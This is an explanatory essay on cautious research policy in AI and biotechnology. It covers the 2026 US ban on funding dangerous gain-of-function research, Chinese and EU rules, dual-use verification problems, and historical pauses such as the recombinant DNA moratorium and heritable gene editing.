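# Cautious national research policy in AI and biotechnology, and what it costs in competition with other states

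## What a cautious national research policy is

A cautious national research policy is a government's decision to fund, permit, release or use less of some kind of research than it could, because the results might do great harm. Governments are rarely cautious about everything at once. On July 20, 2026, the United States Government (2026) banned federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent such as a virus more harmful, and called for such work to end worldwide. Eight weeks later, President Trump dismissed calls to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI). He told reporters that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

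Even the biology policy combines caution with speed. Its ban doesn't cover designing a new form of a biological agent purely on a computer, unless a country or institution on a US list of concern takes part. The ban does apply once someone proposes to make the agent. Where AI and biology overlap, the White House promised only a group to monitor developments, a gap that Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) promptly pointed out. It makes little sense to call a whole country cautious or reckless, because its government makes that choice separately for each field, and sometimes for each part of a policy.

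### The basic terms

The research at issue is dual-use. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), a guide for governments and laboratories, defines dual-use research as work done for peaceful ends whose products someone could deliberately misuse to endanger people, animals, plants or the environment. WHO wrote the definition for biology but adds that the principles also apply to other sciences, and it deals with accidents separately. Because governments tend to fear accidents and misuse together, it is more practical to define dual-use research as research whose results can serve beneficial ends and also cause serious harm, by intent or by accident.

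Read loosely, that definition covers a good deal of science, and much of the argument is about what counts as "serious". No international standard exists for weighing the benefits of dual-use research against its risks, as WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges, so each state sets its own threshold.

Restraint is a state's choice not to fund, permit, release or use something it could. So a country without the computer chips to train a frontier model (an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time) shows no restraint by not training one. Restraint is unilateral when a state holds back regardless of what its rivals do, conditional when it holds back only while they also hold back, and mutual when states agree to hold back together. A moratorium is a temporary stop on a kind of research, usually until rules or evidence exist.

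Competitiveness is a country's standing against others in at least three areas: research output, industry and military capability. A country or region can be strong in one and weak in another. Biotechnology in the European Union supports more than 900,000 jobs and contributes close to €40 billion to the economy, according to the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*. The science behind it is world-class, but Europe lags behind other regions in turning that science into products that sell. Someone who warns that a safety rule will hurt European competitiveness could mean that it will lead to fewer discoveries or to fewer companies, and these claims need separate evidence.

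### Four questions to ask of any cautious policy

A government can stop research, allow it but stop the release of its results, or allow both and forbid certain uses. The American ban applies to research. Draft Chinese rules from October 2026 apply to release. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reported that they would restrict the transfer abroad of 23 AI technologies, including the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of products above certain performance thresholds. Chinese laboratories could still build such models. A rule against putting AI in charge of weapons would restrict use, but not research or publication.

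A cautious national research policy works mainly through funding, law and voluntary promises. A government can withdraw its funding quickly, but that binds only those who take it. Law binds everyone in the country but needs a legislature willing to pass it. Promises are the easiest to obtain, but they tend to be broken when they become hard to keep. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* argues that AI companies' voluntary safeguards are vulnerable to competitive pressure.

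The American ban has no end date, though officials must review the policy at least every four years. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for a looser restriction, a slowdown that gives safety measures time to catch up. A stop that ends with an event instead of a date can last longer than anyone intended, because people will disagree about whether the event has happened.

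Cautious policies also differ in whether they depend on what rivals do. The American ban asks other countries to stop but applies whether or not they do. With AI, the whole objection to restraint was competition with China. Trump could in principle have offered conditional restraint, slowing down if China did. Instead, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said after a summit with President Xi Jinping that a country in the lead should not open its technology to the other side.

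### What AI and biotechnology have in common

The danger in both fields comes largely from knowledge, which spreads more easily than the rare materials and large plants needed for a nuclear weapon. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that an AI model spreads cheaply once its developer releases the weights or the know-how reaches open communities. Biological knowledge is harder to use, because someone with a published genetic sequence still needs a laboratory, training and a supplier of DNA. The Belfer Center judges that these barriers are weakening, partly because AI models can substitute for experience that used to take decades to acquire. Government restraints on release therefore work mostly beforehand. Once the weights or the sequence are out, a government can only try to control materials and uses.

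Civilian and military work also look alike from outside. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, calls the ease of telling them apart "dual-use distinguishability". The idea builds on the security dilemma, a standard concept in international relations, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe, and the other state reacts. A state that cannot tell whether another's project is civilian or military has to allow for the possibility that it is military, so civilian research can set off the same reaction as a weapons programme.

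Kot argues that this ambiguity comes from politics as well as technology. It grows when private companies answer closely to the state and when the civilian and defence industries are interwoven. Kot draws on the history of American export controls, the legal limits on selling technology abroad. For years Washington approved sales to Chinese civilian buyers and refused those that would directly strengthen the military. As China's companies, government and armed forces drew closer together, that distinction became harder to apply, and in October 2022 American officials restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. This is one case, as Kot concedes, and it may not apply elsewhere. But Lakshmy Ramakrishnan, in a commentary for ORF Middle East, makes the same argument for biotechnology, where the tools and skills used to produce a vaccine or track an outbreak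 can also be used to cause an outbreak.

A rival that cannot tell a civilian programme from a military one will also struggle to tell a cancelled programme from a hidden one, so it may not trust a cautious government even when that government's restraint is real.

### Where the two fields differ

American oversight of biology relies heavily on federal funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), there is no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties, and privately funded work mostly escapes federal policy unless it involves certain listed agents and toxins. The July ban has the same gap, and a footnote in it acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take new legislation. Federal funding does affect more than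 the projects it supports, since an institution that accepts federal life-science funds must check all its life-science research against the policy's definitions. Governments have much less financial leverage over frontier AI, because companies pay for the leading models themselves or with investors' money. A government that wants these companies to hold back must legislate or persuade them.

A handful of technology companies make the most advanced language models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* observes that AI tools for biology come from a fairly large number of research groups in several jurisdictions. This changes which rules can work. Lawmakers have identified risky chatbots by the amount of computing power used to train them, because it predicts a chatbot's abilities well. GovAI regards it as an open question whether computing power also predicts the abilities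 of biological tools. A threshold that covers every frontier chatbot could miss a small, specialised model that is more useful to someone working on viruses.

The literature disagrees about how visible AI is to other states. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates chemical and biological weapons as observable, because they need facilities, and AI as unobservable, because it is software. On that view, states could never check a promise to restrict military AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) focuses on chips, which are rather like nuclear material because they are expensive, countable, and made through a concentrated supply chain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar argument from Baker (2023) that verification, or checking that another party keeps its promise, might be manageable for AI if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments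 develop the methods in advance.

These sources partly describe different stages of AI development. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips in places that inspectors could visit, but the finished model can be copied onto a storage device. The "observable" rating for biology looks generous because it puts chemical and biological weapons in one category. Chemical weapons have an international inspectorate, while Ramakrishnan is still calling for stronger verification under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. A vaccine plant is easy to find, but it is harder to tell what its staff intend.

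The perceived reward for being first varies by technology. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes the strategic value of chemical and biological weapons as limited and purely military, and says there is a strong taboo against them. It describes the value of AI as extreme, both economically and militarily, and as a source of prestige. Biotechnology as a whole is also considered valuable. A US commission has warned that China's growing biotechnology sector could overtake America's, and the July ban opens with a commitment to American leadership in the field. But few people expect research that makes viruses spread more easily to create a major industry, and the ban does not affect most of biotechnology.

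Removing the danger from AI while keeping its benefits is much harder. A general-purpose model that writes software for a bank can also help an army. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests, and Hickey (2024), discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, wants engineers to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. *The Tragedy of Productivity* therefore goes too far when it calls civilian and military AI completely inseparable. Still, the harder it is to separate the danger from the benefits, the more of the benefits a cautious government gives up. This partly explains why Washington was cautious in July and not in September. But Trump also likened the warnings about AI to a series of supposed hoaxes, and a government that does not believe in a danger has no need to weigh it against anything.

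### Where the United States, China and the EU stood in late 2026

In biology, the United States withheld public money from the most dangerous experiments but left large gaps elsewhere. DNA synthesis screening, which checks orders for custom DNA and the customers who place them for signs of danger, was not mandatory across the whole private market. The United States also guarded against China through the Biosecure Act of December 2025, which restricts federal agencies' dealings with Chinese biotechnology companies that officials consider a security risk. In AI, the safeguards on frontier models were mostly voluntary, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described a Congress too divided to act. Trump and Xi agreed in September on a channel for discussing AI's risks and benefits and for communicating when something goes wrong, according to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려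 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, but this did not commit either country to hold anything back.

China was adding rules for AI while still pursuing growth. On November 3 an official of its planning agency announced faster AI legislation and safety standards covering models from development to use. The agency also planned transition periods and sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under supervision, and promised to keep encouraging open AI development until 2030, as Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reported. In biotechnology, China had tightened its rules on human genetic data, and the October draft on exports would add five biomedical technologies, among them proprietary platforms for cell and gene therapy. The whole package targets industries where China has a growing edge. The commerce ministry defended the AI part of the draft as a guard against misuse, while a consultant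 who advises on China read the package as a signal that Beijing will keep acting even though its relations with the West are steadier. Both explanations may well be right, and foreign governments cannot easily separate the motives.

The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, took effect in August 2024. In biotechnology, the EU was loosening some rules and proposing others. The Parliament voted in June 2026 to ease access to gene-edited plants, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). The proposed European Biotech Act is mainly about industrial competitiveness, but it would also impose screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines that make DNA, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. In the proposal published by the Council of the EU, the European Commission argues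 for these duties partly on the grounds that national screening rules differ or do not exist. The act was still a proposal in October 2026. When a committee of Austria's upper house debated it that month, one member objected to new bureaucratic hurdles and another insisted that faster procedures must not lower standards, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026).

### From a tool to a risk

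The rules a government adopts affect risk indirectly. They change what laboratories and companies do at home, rivals respond, and the resulting level of danger depends on what everyone is then doing. A list of rules is therefore not enough to determine how much safer a country has become.

A government chooses its policy tool but doesn't directly control how researchers, companies and rival states respond. If it bans public money for a class of experiments, some groups at home drop the work and others look for private funding. A rival state might drop it too, carry on as before, or recruit the scientists. Ramakrishnan warns that restrictions on funding and collaboration can push experiments into less regulated places, where fewer people watch them. A slowdown in AI might lead companies to spend some months on safety instead of on more capable models. Both sides gain time if the rival slows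 down as well, but if it uses those months to catch up, the cautious country has a smaller lead and perhaps a less careful competitor.

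## Refusing public money for dangerous biology

A government that wants less of some kind of research can stop paying for it. The United States has done so with gain-of-function research three times in twelve years: a pause from 2014 to 2017, a freeze that began in 2025, and the ban of July 2026. Deciding which experiments to stop is harder than withdrawing the money, and American officials have never settled that question for long.

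### From a pause to a ban

Two research projects on H5N1, a bird flu virus, set off the dispute in 2011. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had paid for both. H5N1 killed an estimated 60% of people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), supporters of such work wanted to learn how a virus like this might adapt to humans before it did so in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape from a laboratory, or that someone would misuse the published results.

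Safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014 prompted the White House to halt new funding, from October 17 of that year, for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier to catch through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases.) The U.S. Government (2014) said it had stopped the affected work under contract but was only asking scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The head of an agency could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

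NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. By a later count, 21 projects were halted. NIH let some of them go ahead during the pause, and a handful of influenza and MERS studies were still waiting for a decision when it ended, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. Officials had expected to write a new policy in 12 months, but it took them 38.

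The Department of Health and Human Services issued that policy, a review framework, in December 2017. Projects expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential could again receive federal money, but only after extra review. No other department set up an equivalent process. Outside experts mostly welcomed the framework, though CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported complaints that it left open how scientists should publish risky results.

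In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a broader policy that combined the rules on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but never properly did. On May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Two days later, NIH said in its *Implementation Update* that it had dropped its plans for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function work. That July the Congressional Research Service (2025) still found it unclear whether the older policies applied in the meantime. The deadline passed in early September 2025, and the replacement came more than ten months later.

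Officials froze existing projects while they waited. Under a June 2025 notice, which the University of Maine reproduced for its researchers, NIH would terminate its support for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign organisations in countries of concern or in countries with poor oversight. It would suspend its support for all other dangerous gain-of-function projects. In July it suspended about 40 projects. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them and reported that NIH, in a letter to the White House, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

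Even people who wanted gain-of-function research to stop criticized the list, complaining that it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public (Reason, 2025). This work was included partly because NIH's leaders didn't want the list narrowed. Staff at its infectious-disease institute had listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged harmless. NIH's principal deputy director ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH later defended the order in a post, republished in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that called the staff's own assessment inappropriate. The 2025 figures therefore show how many projects somebody thought worth checking, not how many were dangerous.

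A year later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) stated that all the work flagged in 2025 was still on hold.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The policy dated July 20, 2026 replaced all of these arrangements. Under it, research on a biological agent counts as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

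1. making the agent more harmful (a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules);
2. weakening the immune response to it, or a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
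6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that has been eradicated or gone extinct.

Besides having an outcome on the list, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial damage to areas such as public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. The United States Government gives as examples a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Dangerous information can also count. In a footnote, the government asks officials to weigh any help the research would give to new medicines against these harms.

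Earlier American rules relied heavily on lists of pathogens. The 2026 policy instead bases review on what an experiment might lead to, so a newly discovered virus doesn't escape review just because it isn't listed. The drawback is that someone has to predict an experiment's result before it is done.

The policy deals with that uncertainty by creating a category of "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the seven outcomes. Agencies can fund it, but only after outside reviewers have checked that it won't turn into the banned kind. The boundary between the two categories is blurry. Research has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and it is banned if it carries a "substantial risk" of that outcome. The policy doesn't define "substantial", so a 10% chance is certainly non-trivial, but it is unclear whether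 it would trigger the ban.

### How one proposal would fare

Suppose a university virologist wants to know how a farm-animal virus might become resistant to the drug vets use against it. If she plans to make a resistant virus, her project seeks the third outcome on the list. A resistant strain that escaped could close export markets to farmers, so the project probably meets the test of societal consequences too, in which case federal money can't pay for it.

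She redesigns the study around resistant samples that vets have already collected from sick animals. She no longer means to create anything new, but the virus might still change in her laboratory. Before she applies, she has to attest in writing whether the work meets either definition, and she attests that it is potentially dangerous.

Her university must have a review body of at least five people with relevant expertise and no stake in the project. Together they write a first analysis of risks and benefits, and a designated official at the university certifies that the application is accurate. If the funding agency likes the proposal, it asks for a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. She might offer to use a weakened strain, restrict access to the laboratory and warn journals before submitting a paper.

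The file then goes to a single review body for the whole government, with members from fields such as microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. The body is supposed to answer within 90 calendar days of receiving the papers, "to the extent practicable". In a declared emergency or for critical national security work, an agency can ask for an answer within 30 days. The agency decides after receiving the body's recommendation.

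Say she gets the money. The university's reviewers check at least once a year that she is following the plan. In the second year one of her samples starts to spread between animals more easily than it should. She has to stop immediately and, within 24 hours, notify the university's reviewers, its designated official and the agency.

She could have avoided most of this by attesting at the start that her work was harmless. The agency is supposed to check every attestation, and the government-wide body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative ones each year. The policy sets no minimum, so an underfunded review body could audit very few and still comply.

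The penalties are heavy enough to matter even if audits are rare. A researcher who makes a false attestation, or who fails to recognise and report that a project has become dangerous, can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The government can treat one scientist's violation as a violation by the whole university. Universities must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which allows the government to sue people who obtain federal money with false statements. A university's lawyers will probably tell researchers to declare anything doubtful. Some researchers will choose another topic instead, and official counts of banned projects will not include the proposals they decided not to write.

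### What the ban leaves out

The policy leaves a sizeable gap for privately funded work. A consultancy cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens was in the private sector. The policy "strongly" encourages companies that take no federal money to set up similar checks, and those that don't may find it harder to win federal money later. Universities with federal life-science funding must report any dangerous projects that someone else is paying for. They report every year to their main federal funder, which may treat the reports as confidential business information. Officials therefore learn more about private work but gain no power to stop it. A working group will consider whether to extend the rules to privately funded research.

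The exemption for computer design has a precedent in the 2014 pause, but it matters more now. In 2014, researchers modeled viruses on computers mainly to avoid handling real ones. AI tools have since made computer design more useful to people who intend to make what they design.

The weakest point may be the definition, because competent people can apply it to the same experiment and disagree. In the best-known example, from the 2014 pause, researchers on an NIH-funded project gave a bat coronavirus the spike proteins of other coronaviruses, which viruses use to attach to their hosts. Part of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The altered virus could infect human cells, and some critics argued that the pause should have stopped the project. Others replied that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers hadn't enhanced anything. NIH reportedly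 agreed with them. This disagreement over what "enhanced" means turned bitter after COVID-19, whose origin investigators still dispute.

The 2026 wording would settle some of these cases, though not all, because research can now fall under the ban if it runs a substantial risk of a listed outcome, whatever the researchers intended. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) sees the grey area as a strength, because no list could anticipate everything biologists will come up with. He also reads the policy as banning anything in the seven categories, including bringing back the 1918 influenza virus. That goes slightly further than the text, because research must also meet the test of societal consequences. It is hard to see how reviving the 1918 virus could fail that test, but many less famous experiments could.

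### Research abroad

The policy treats foreign research differently. Federal agencies may not fund life-science research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The ban applies even to harmless experiments, so it covers a study of crop yields as well as one of bird flu. The drafters cite public health, economic security and national security as reasons for controlling work abroad, so here the policy combines restraint over dangerous research with competition between states.

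In any other country, before an agency funds research that might threaten health or security, it must assess whether the institution can oversee the work to American standards. Researchers must name their foreign collaborators and report changes. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology opposes much of the policy but told CIDRAP that it was a step towards getting the rest of the world to meet American standards.

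He has a point, at least for countries that want the money. American grants give the laboratories that depend on them a reason to improve their safety. Once the grants to a country of concern end, its laboratories lose that reason, and American officials lose whatever reports and inspections came with the money. But the Wuhan project suggests that a distant funder may have had little control to begin with, since the funder and its critics could not agree on whether the work was covered.

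### The dispute over lost vaccines

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) led the opposition. ASM (2026) argued that the policy's broad definitions, ambiguous line between "dangerous" and "potential", and high penalties will shut down whole areas of research and leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Segal wanted the government to spend money on safe facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked which specific gap in existing oversight another committee was supposed to fill.

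The scientific argument behind these complaints is that a few mutations in a virus can make a working vaccine fail. Researchers who know which mutations matter can look for them in samples from farms and hospitals, then choose better strains for a vaccine stockpile. Supporters also hope to find drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Opponents answer that gain-of-function experiments have not led to such drugs and that safer methods, such as computer modelling or research on universal vaccines, could work as well.

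The government denies that it is giving any of this up. On the policy's web page, it says that it doesn't intend to impede basic or applied research, that developing essential medical products remains legal, and that one clear standard will replace several subjective ones and restore public trust. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition of research that could significantly endanger American lives. He argued in a newspaper article that Nextgov quoted that some categories of research are too risky to pursue.

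The two sides are partly arguing about different things. ASM is mostly worried about research done before there is a product to develop. A team studying how a pathogen might evade a vaccine is asking a question that vaccine makers need answered, but it may also be working towards the second outcome on the banned list. Permission to develop the eventual vaccine doesn't help that team. The government could reply that such a project can still get funding if it is only potentially dangerous, or if its benefits outweigh its risks. Whether that answers ASM's worry depends on how the reviewers judge projects, and they have no record yet.

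The events of 2025 support ASM on one point. When officials hurriedly applied a broad definition, more than half of the suspended projects that the Treatment Action Group counted were on tuberculosis, which is already widespread. In a July 2025 letter, ASM and its co-signatories warned that the suspensions were delaying treatments and diagnostic tests, and pointed out that the affected research had already gone through a high level of review. But the 2026 policy at least provides a review process, which the 2025 freeze lacked.

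Neither side can offer much evidence on the larger question. ASM named no vaccine that the ban would prevent, and the government has published no estimate of the accidents it would avoid. Some of the data don't exist, because American laboratories report accidents to different agencies under different rules, or only to their own institution, and no one collects all the reports. This makes it very difficult to estimate how often an altered virus might escape. Some researchers conclude that the risks and benefits can't be weighed reliably, while others note that engineers and regulators in other fields routinely make such estimates with incomplete data. The ban makes the most sense to people who think a single escape could start a pandemic, because then even a low probability outweighs a good deal of lost knowledge. It seems risky to people who expect the next pandemic to come from a natural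 mutation that scientists could have anticipated.

### Waiting for the details

The policy sets staggered deadlines, all counted from July 20, 2026, though several reports said it would take effect in mid-November. Agencies had 90 days, until October 18, to set up the government-wide review body. They had 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to universities, and officials had until the same day to publish the list of foreign entities of concern. Universities have 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to create their own review bodies. Departments have until then to publish guidance specific to their missions and to add the new conditions to grants and contracts.

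The November deadline seems to have slipped, at least at NIH. On November 24, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes for its researchers, included other NIH notices from that month but still showed no NIH guidance on the policy, and it advised institutions to keep watching for it. Meanwhile, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a separate biosafety policy that would extend the agency's laboratory safety rules from genetically engineered material to all biological hazards, while reducing administrative requirements for low-risk work. NIH took comments until October 19 and has not issued a final version.

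The delay matters most to the scientists whose projects NIH stopped in 2025. Those projects stay suspended until both the guidance and the review body exist. By late November 2026, the projects suspended in July 2025 had been on hold for about 16 months, four months longer than officials once expected the entire 2014 pause to last.

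## Pausing a field until rules exist

A moratorium differs from a ban mainly because the people who call it expect to lift it. They stop certain experiments, find out how dangerous the work is, write rules, and let the work resume under them. Scientists can also call a moratorium, but unlike governments, they can only ask their colleagues to stop.

Ending a moratorium is harder than starting one. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it may arrive before anyone has learned anything. Waiting for evidence instead won't work if the only way to measure the danger is to run the experiments that the pause forbids.

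### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned him to object, and Berg postponed that step, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH during the dispute that followed.

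Within two years, the question concerned many more laboratories. Researchers had found an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves ends that stick to each other, so they could join DNA from almost any two sources. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy gave the job to Berg.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The pause would last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the new molecules from spreading. The signatories also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international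 meeting early the next year. They admitted that the risk was only potential, since almost no data existed. Two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had done some of the leading experiments themselves.

Nobody could punish a scientist who ignored the letter, but Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the moratorium "was universally observed". Berg is not a neutral witness, and no one inspected laboratories, so it is safer to say that there was no known breach. Cheating would have gained a scientist little. As Fredrickson points out, researchers get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have meant admitting to it.

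Most other countries joined the pause. Britain's Medical Research Council set up a working party to decide how British scientists should respond. The letter caused some resentment, notably from Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut bacteria. *Nature* had dropped a word when it printed the letter, which made it look as if Berg's group wanted to stop research that Anderson had been doing for years. About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, some 60 of them from 12 other countries, including the Soviet Union. There is no sign that foreign laboratories used the pause to get ahead in open research. This does not rule out secret military work, and the conference did not discuss biological weapons.

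### How Asilomar ended the pause

The meeting nearly broke down over details. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the strict categories that one working group proposed. Another group put experiments with mammalian DNA in the highest risk class, which dismayed researchers who would then need one of the few high-containment laboratories. Fredrickson writes that they all faced the same difficulty, since finding out whether the suspect experiments were dangerous meant doing them.

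Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, promoted the use of weakened bacteria and viruses that would die outside the laboratory. This "biological containment" would make an escape less harmful even if nobody knew how harmful the original organism was. A panel of lawyers also encouraged agreement, perhaps unintentionally, by describing the lawsuits and government controls that might follow if the scientists failed to agree. On the last morning only four or five people, among them Watson and Cohen, voted against the organisers' statement.

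Berg, Baltimore and colleagues concluded in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that most work could resume, with precautions that matched its estimated risk. The four levels of precaution ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. A few experiments stayed on hold, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

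The day after the Asilomar conference closed in February 1975, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments had lasted seven months. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, and Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH director Donald Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because NIH could revise them quickly. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 but passed none. The guidelines still had some force because a scientist who broke them could lose NIH funding.

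The seven-month pause produced very little data, but it did produce rules under which scientists could gather data and a committee that could later change those rules. Most of the learning came after the pause. In 1977, scientists at a meeting in Falmouth concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979 and eased the rules for that bacterium, because no experiment with it had caused harm.

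### Whether American biotechnology lost ground

The best comparison is *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* (1984), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. It compared the United States with Japan, West Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. The other five had all adopted research guidelines similar to NIH's, and by then the American guidelines were the least restrictive of the six. More than 85% of American recombinant DNA work took place at the lowest containment levels.

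Japan had the strictest rules. A Japanese company needed government permission to work with more than 20 litres of culture, which it had to do before it could sell a product, and only six companies had obtained permission. Switzerland still used an earlier, stricter edition of the American guidelines. So the countries that had copied American caution were slower to relax it, although Britain was more lenient than the United States about making insulin and interferon.

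American industry did well in these years. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, opened in 1976, the same year as the guidelines. Private American investment in the new genetic techniques passed $1 billion in 1983. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment found American companies at a disadvantage in some areas, mainly because drug approval was slow and costly and they couldn't export unapproved drugs. These obstacles came from ordinary drug laws unconnected to the moratorium. In 1991 the Office still ranked the country first in biotechnology, according to Eisner's *Report Cites Threats To U.S. Leadership In Biotechnology*.

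The recombinant DNA moratorium is good evidence that a country can pause research briefly without losing its industrial lead. It is weaker evidence that pauses in general do little harm, because the United States had by far the most molecular biologists when it stopped, and its rivals stopped too. No one has measured how much research the strict early guidelines delayed between 1976 and 1979, but it could easily be more than the moratorium did.

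### Heritable gene editing

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place in a cell. An edit to an embryo, egg or sperm is called heritable because the resulting child can pass it on. Edits to a patient's blood cells are not passed on to the patient's children.

Scientists tried to repeat Asilomar in December 2015, when an international summit in Washington called for restraint on heritable editing. *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015), a report reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project, called the Chinese Academy of Sciences' participation a coup, because Chinese researchers had seemed to be heading towards clinical use on their own. The academies behind the summit had no regulatory power, but many governments did, and heritable editing is now illegal in much of the world. The United States bans it through the federal budget. In 2015 Congress barred the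 Food and Drug Administration from spending money on applications to begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a provision Congress has to renew every year.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to make them resistant to HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). There was also a third embryo. China jailed him for three years and changed its law, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford lawyer Hank Greely. He has since left prison and returned to gene-editing research, without government support.

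The pause had failed to prevent such births, which was its whole purpose, but the failure did not set off a race between states. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel expects little cooperation between China and the United States on human genetic engineering and fears a race to the bottom in ethical standards. China's treatment of He Jiankui is evidence against that, though only about the past. Drexel worries mostly about what happens once AI makes it possible to select or design human traits much more precisely, when a government might see more to gain.

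For now, the pressure comes from companies. In May 2025 three organisations from the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes these penalties: tougher national laws, no money or academic rewards for people who do unapproved work, and limits on their access to equipment and materials. Bruce Levine, a former president of one of the organisations, said it would be at least ten years before scientists had the tools to make heritable editing safe. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force.

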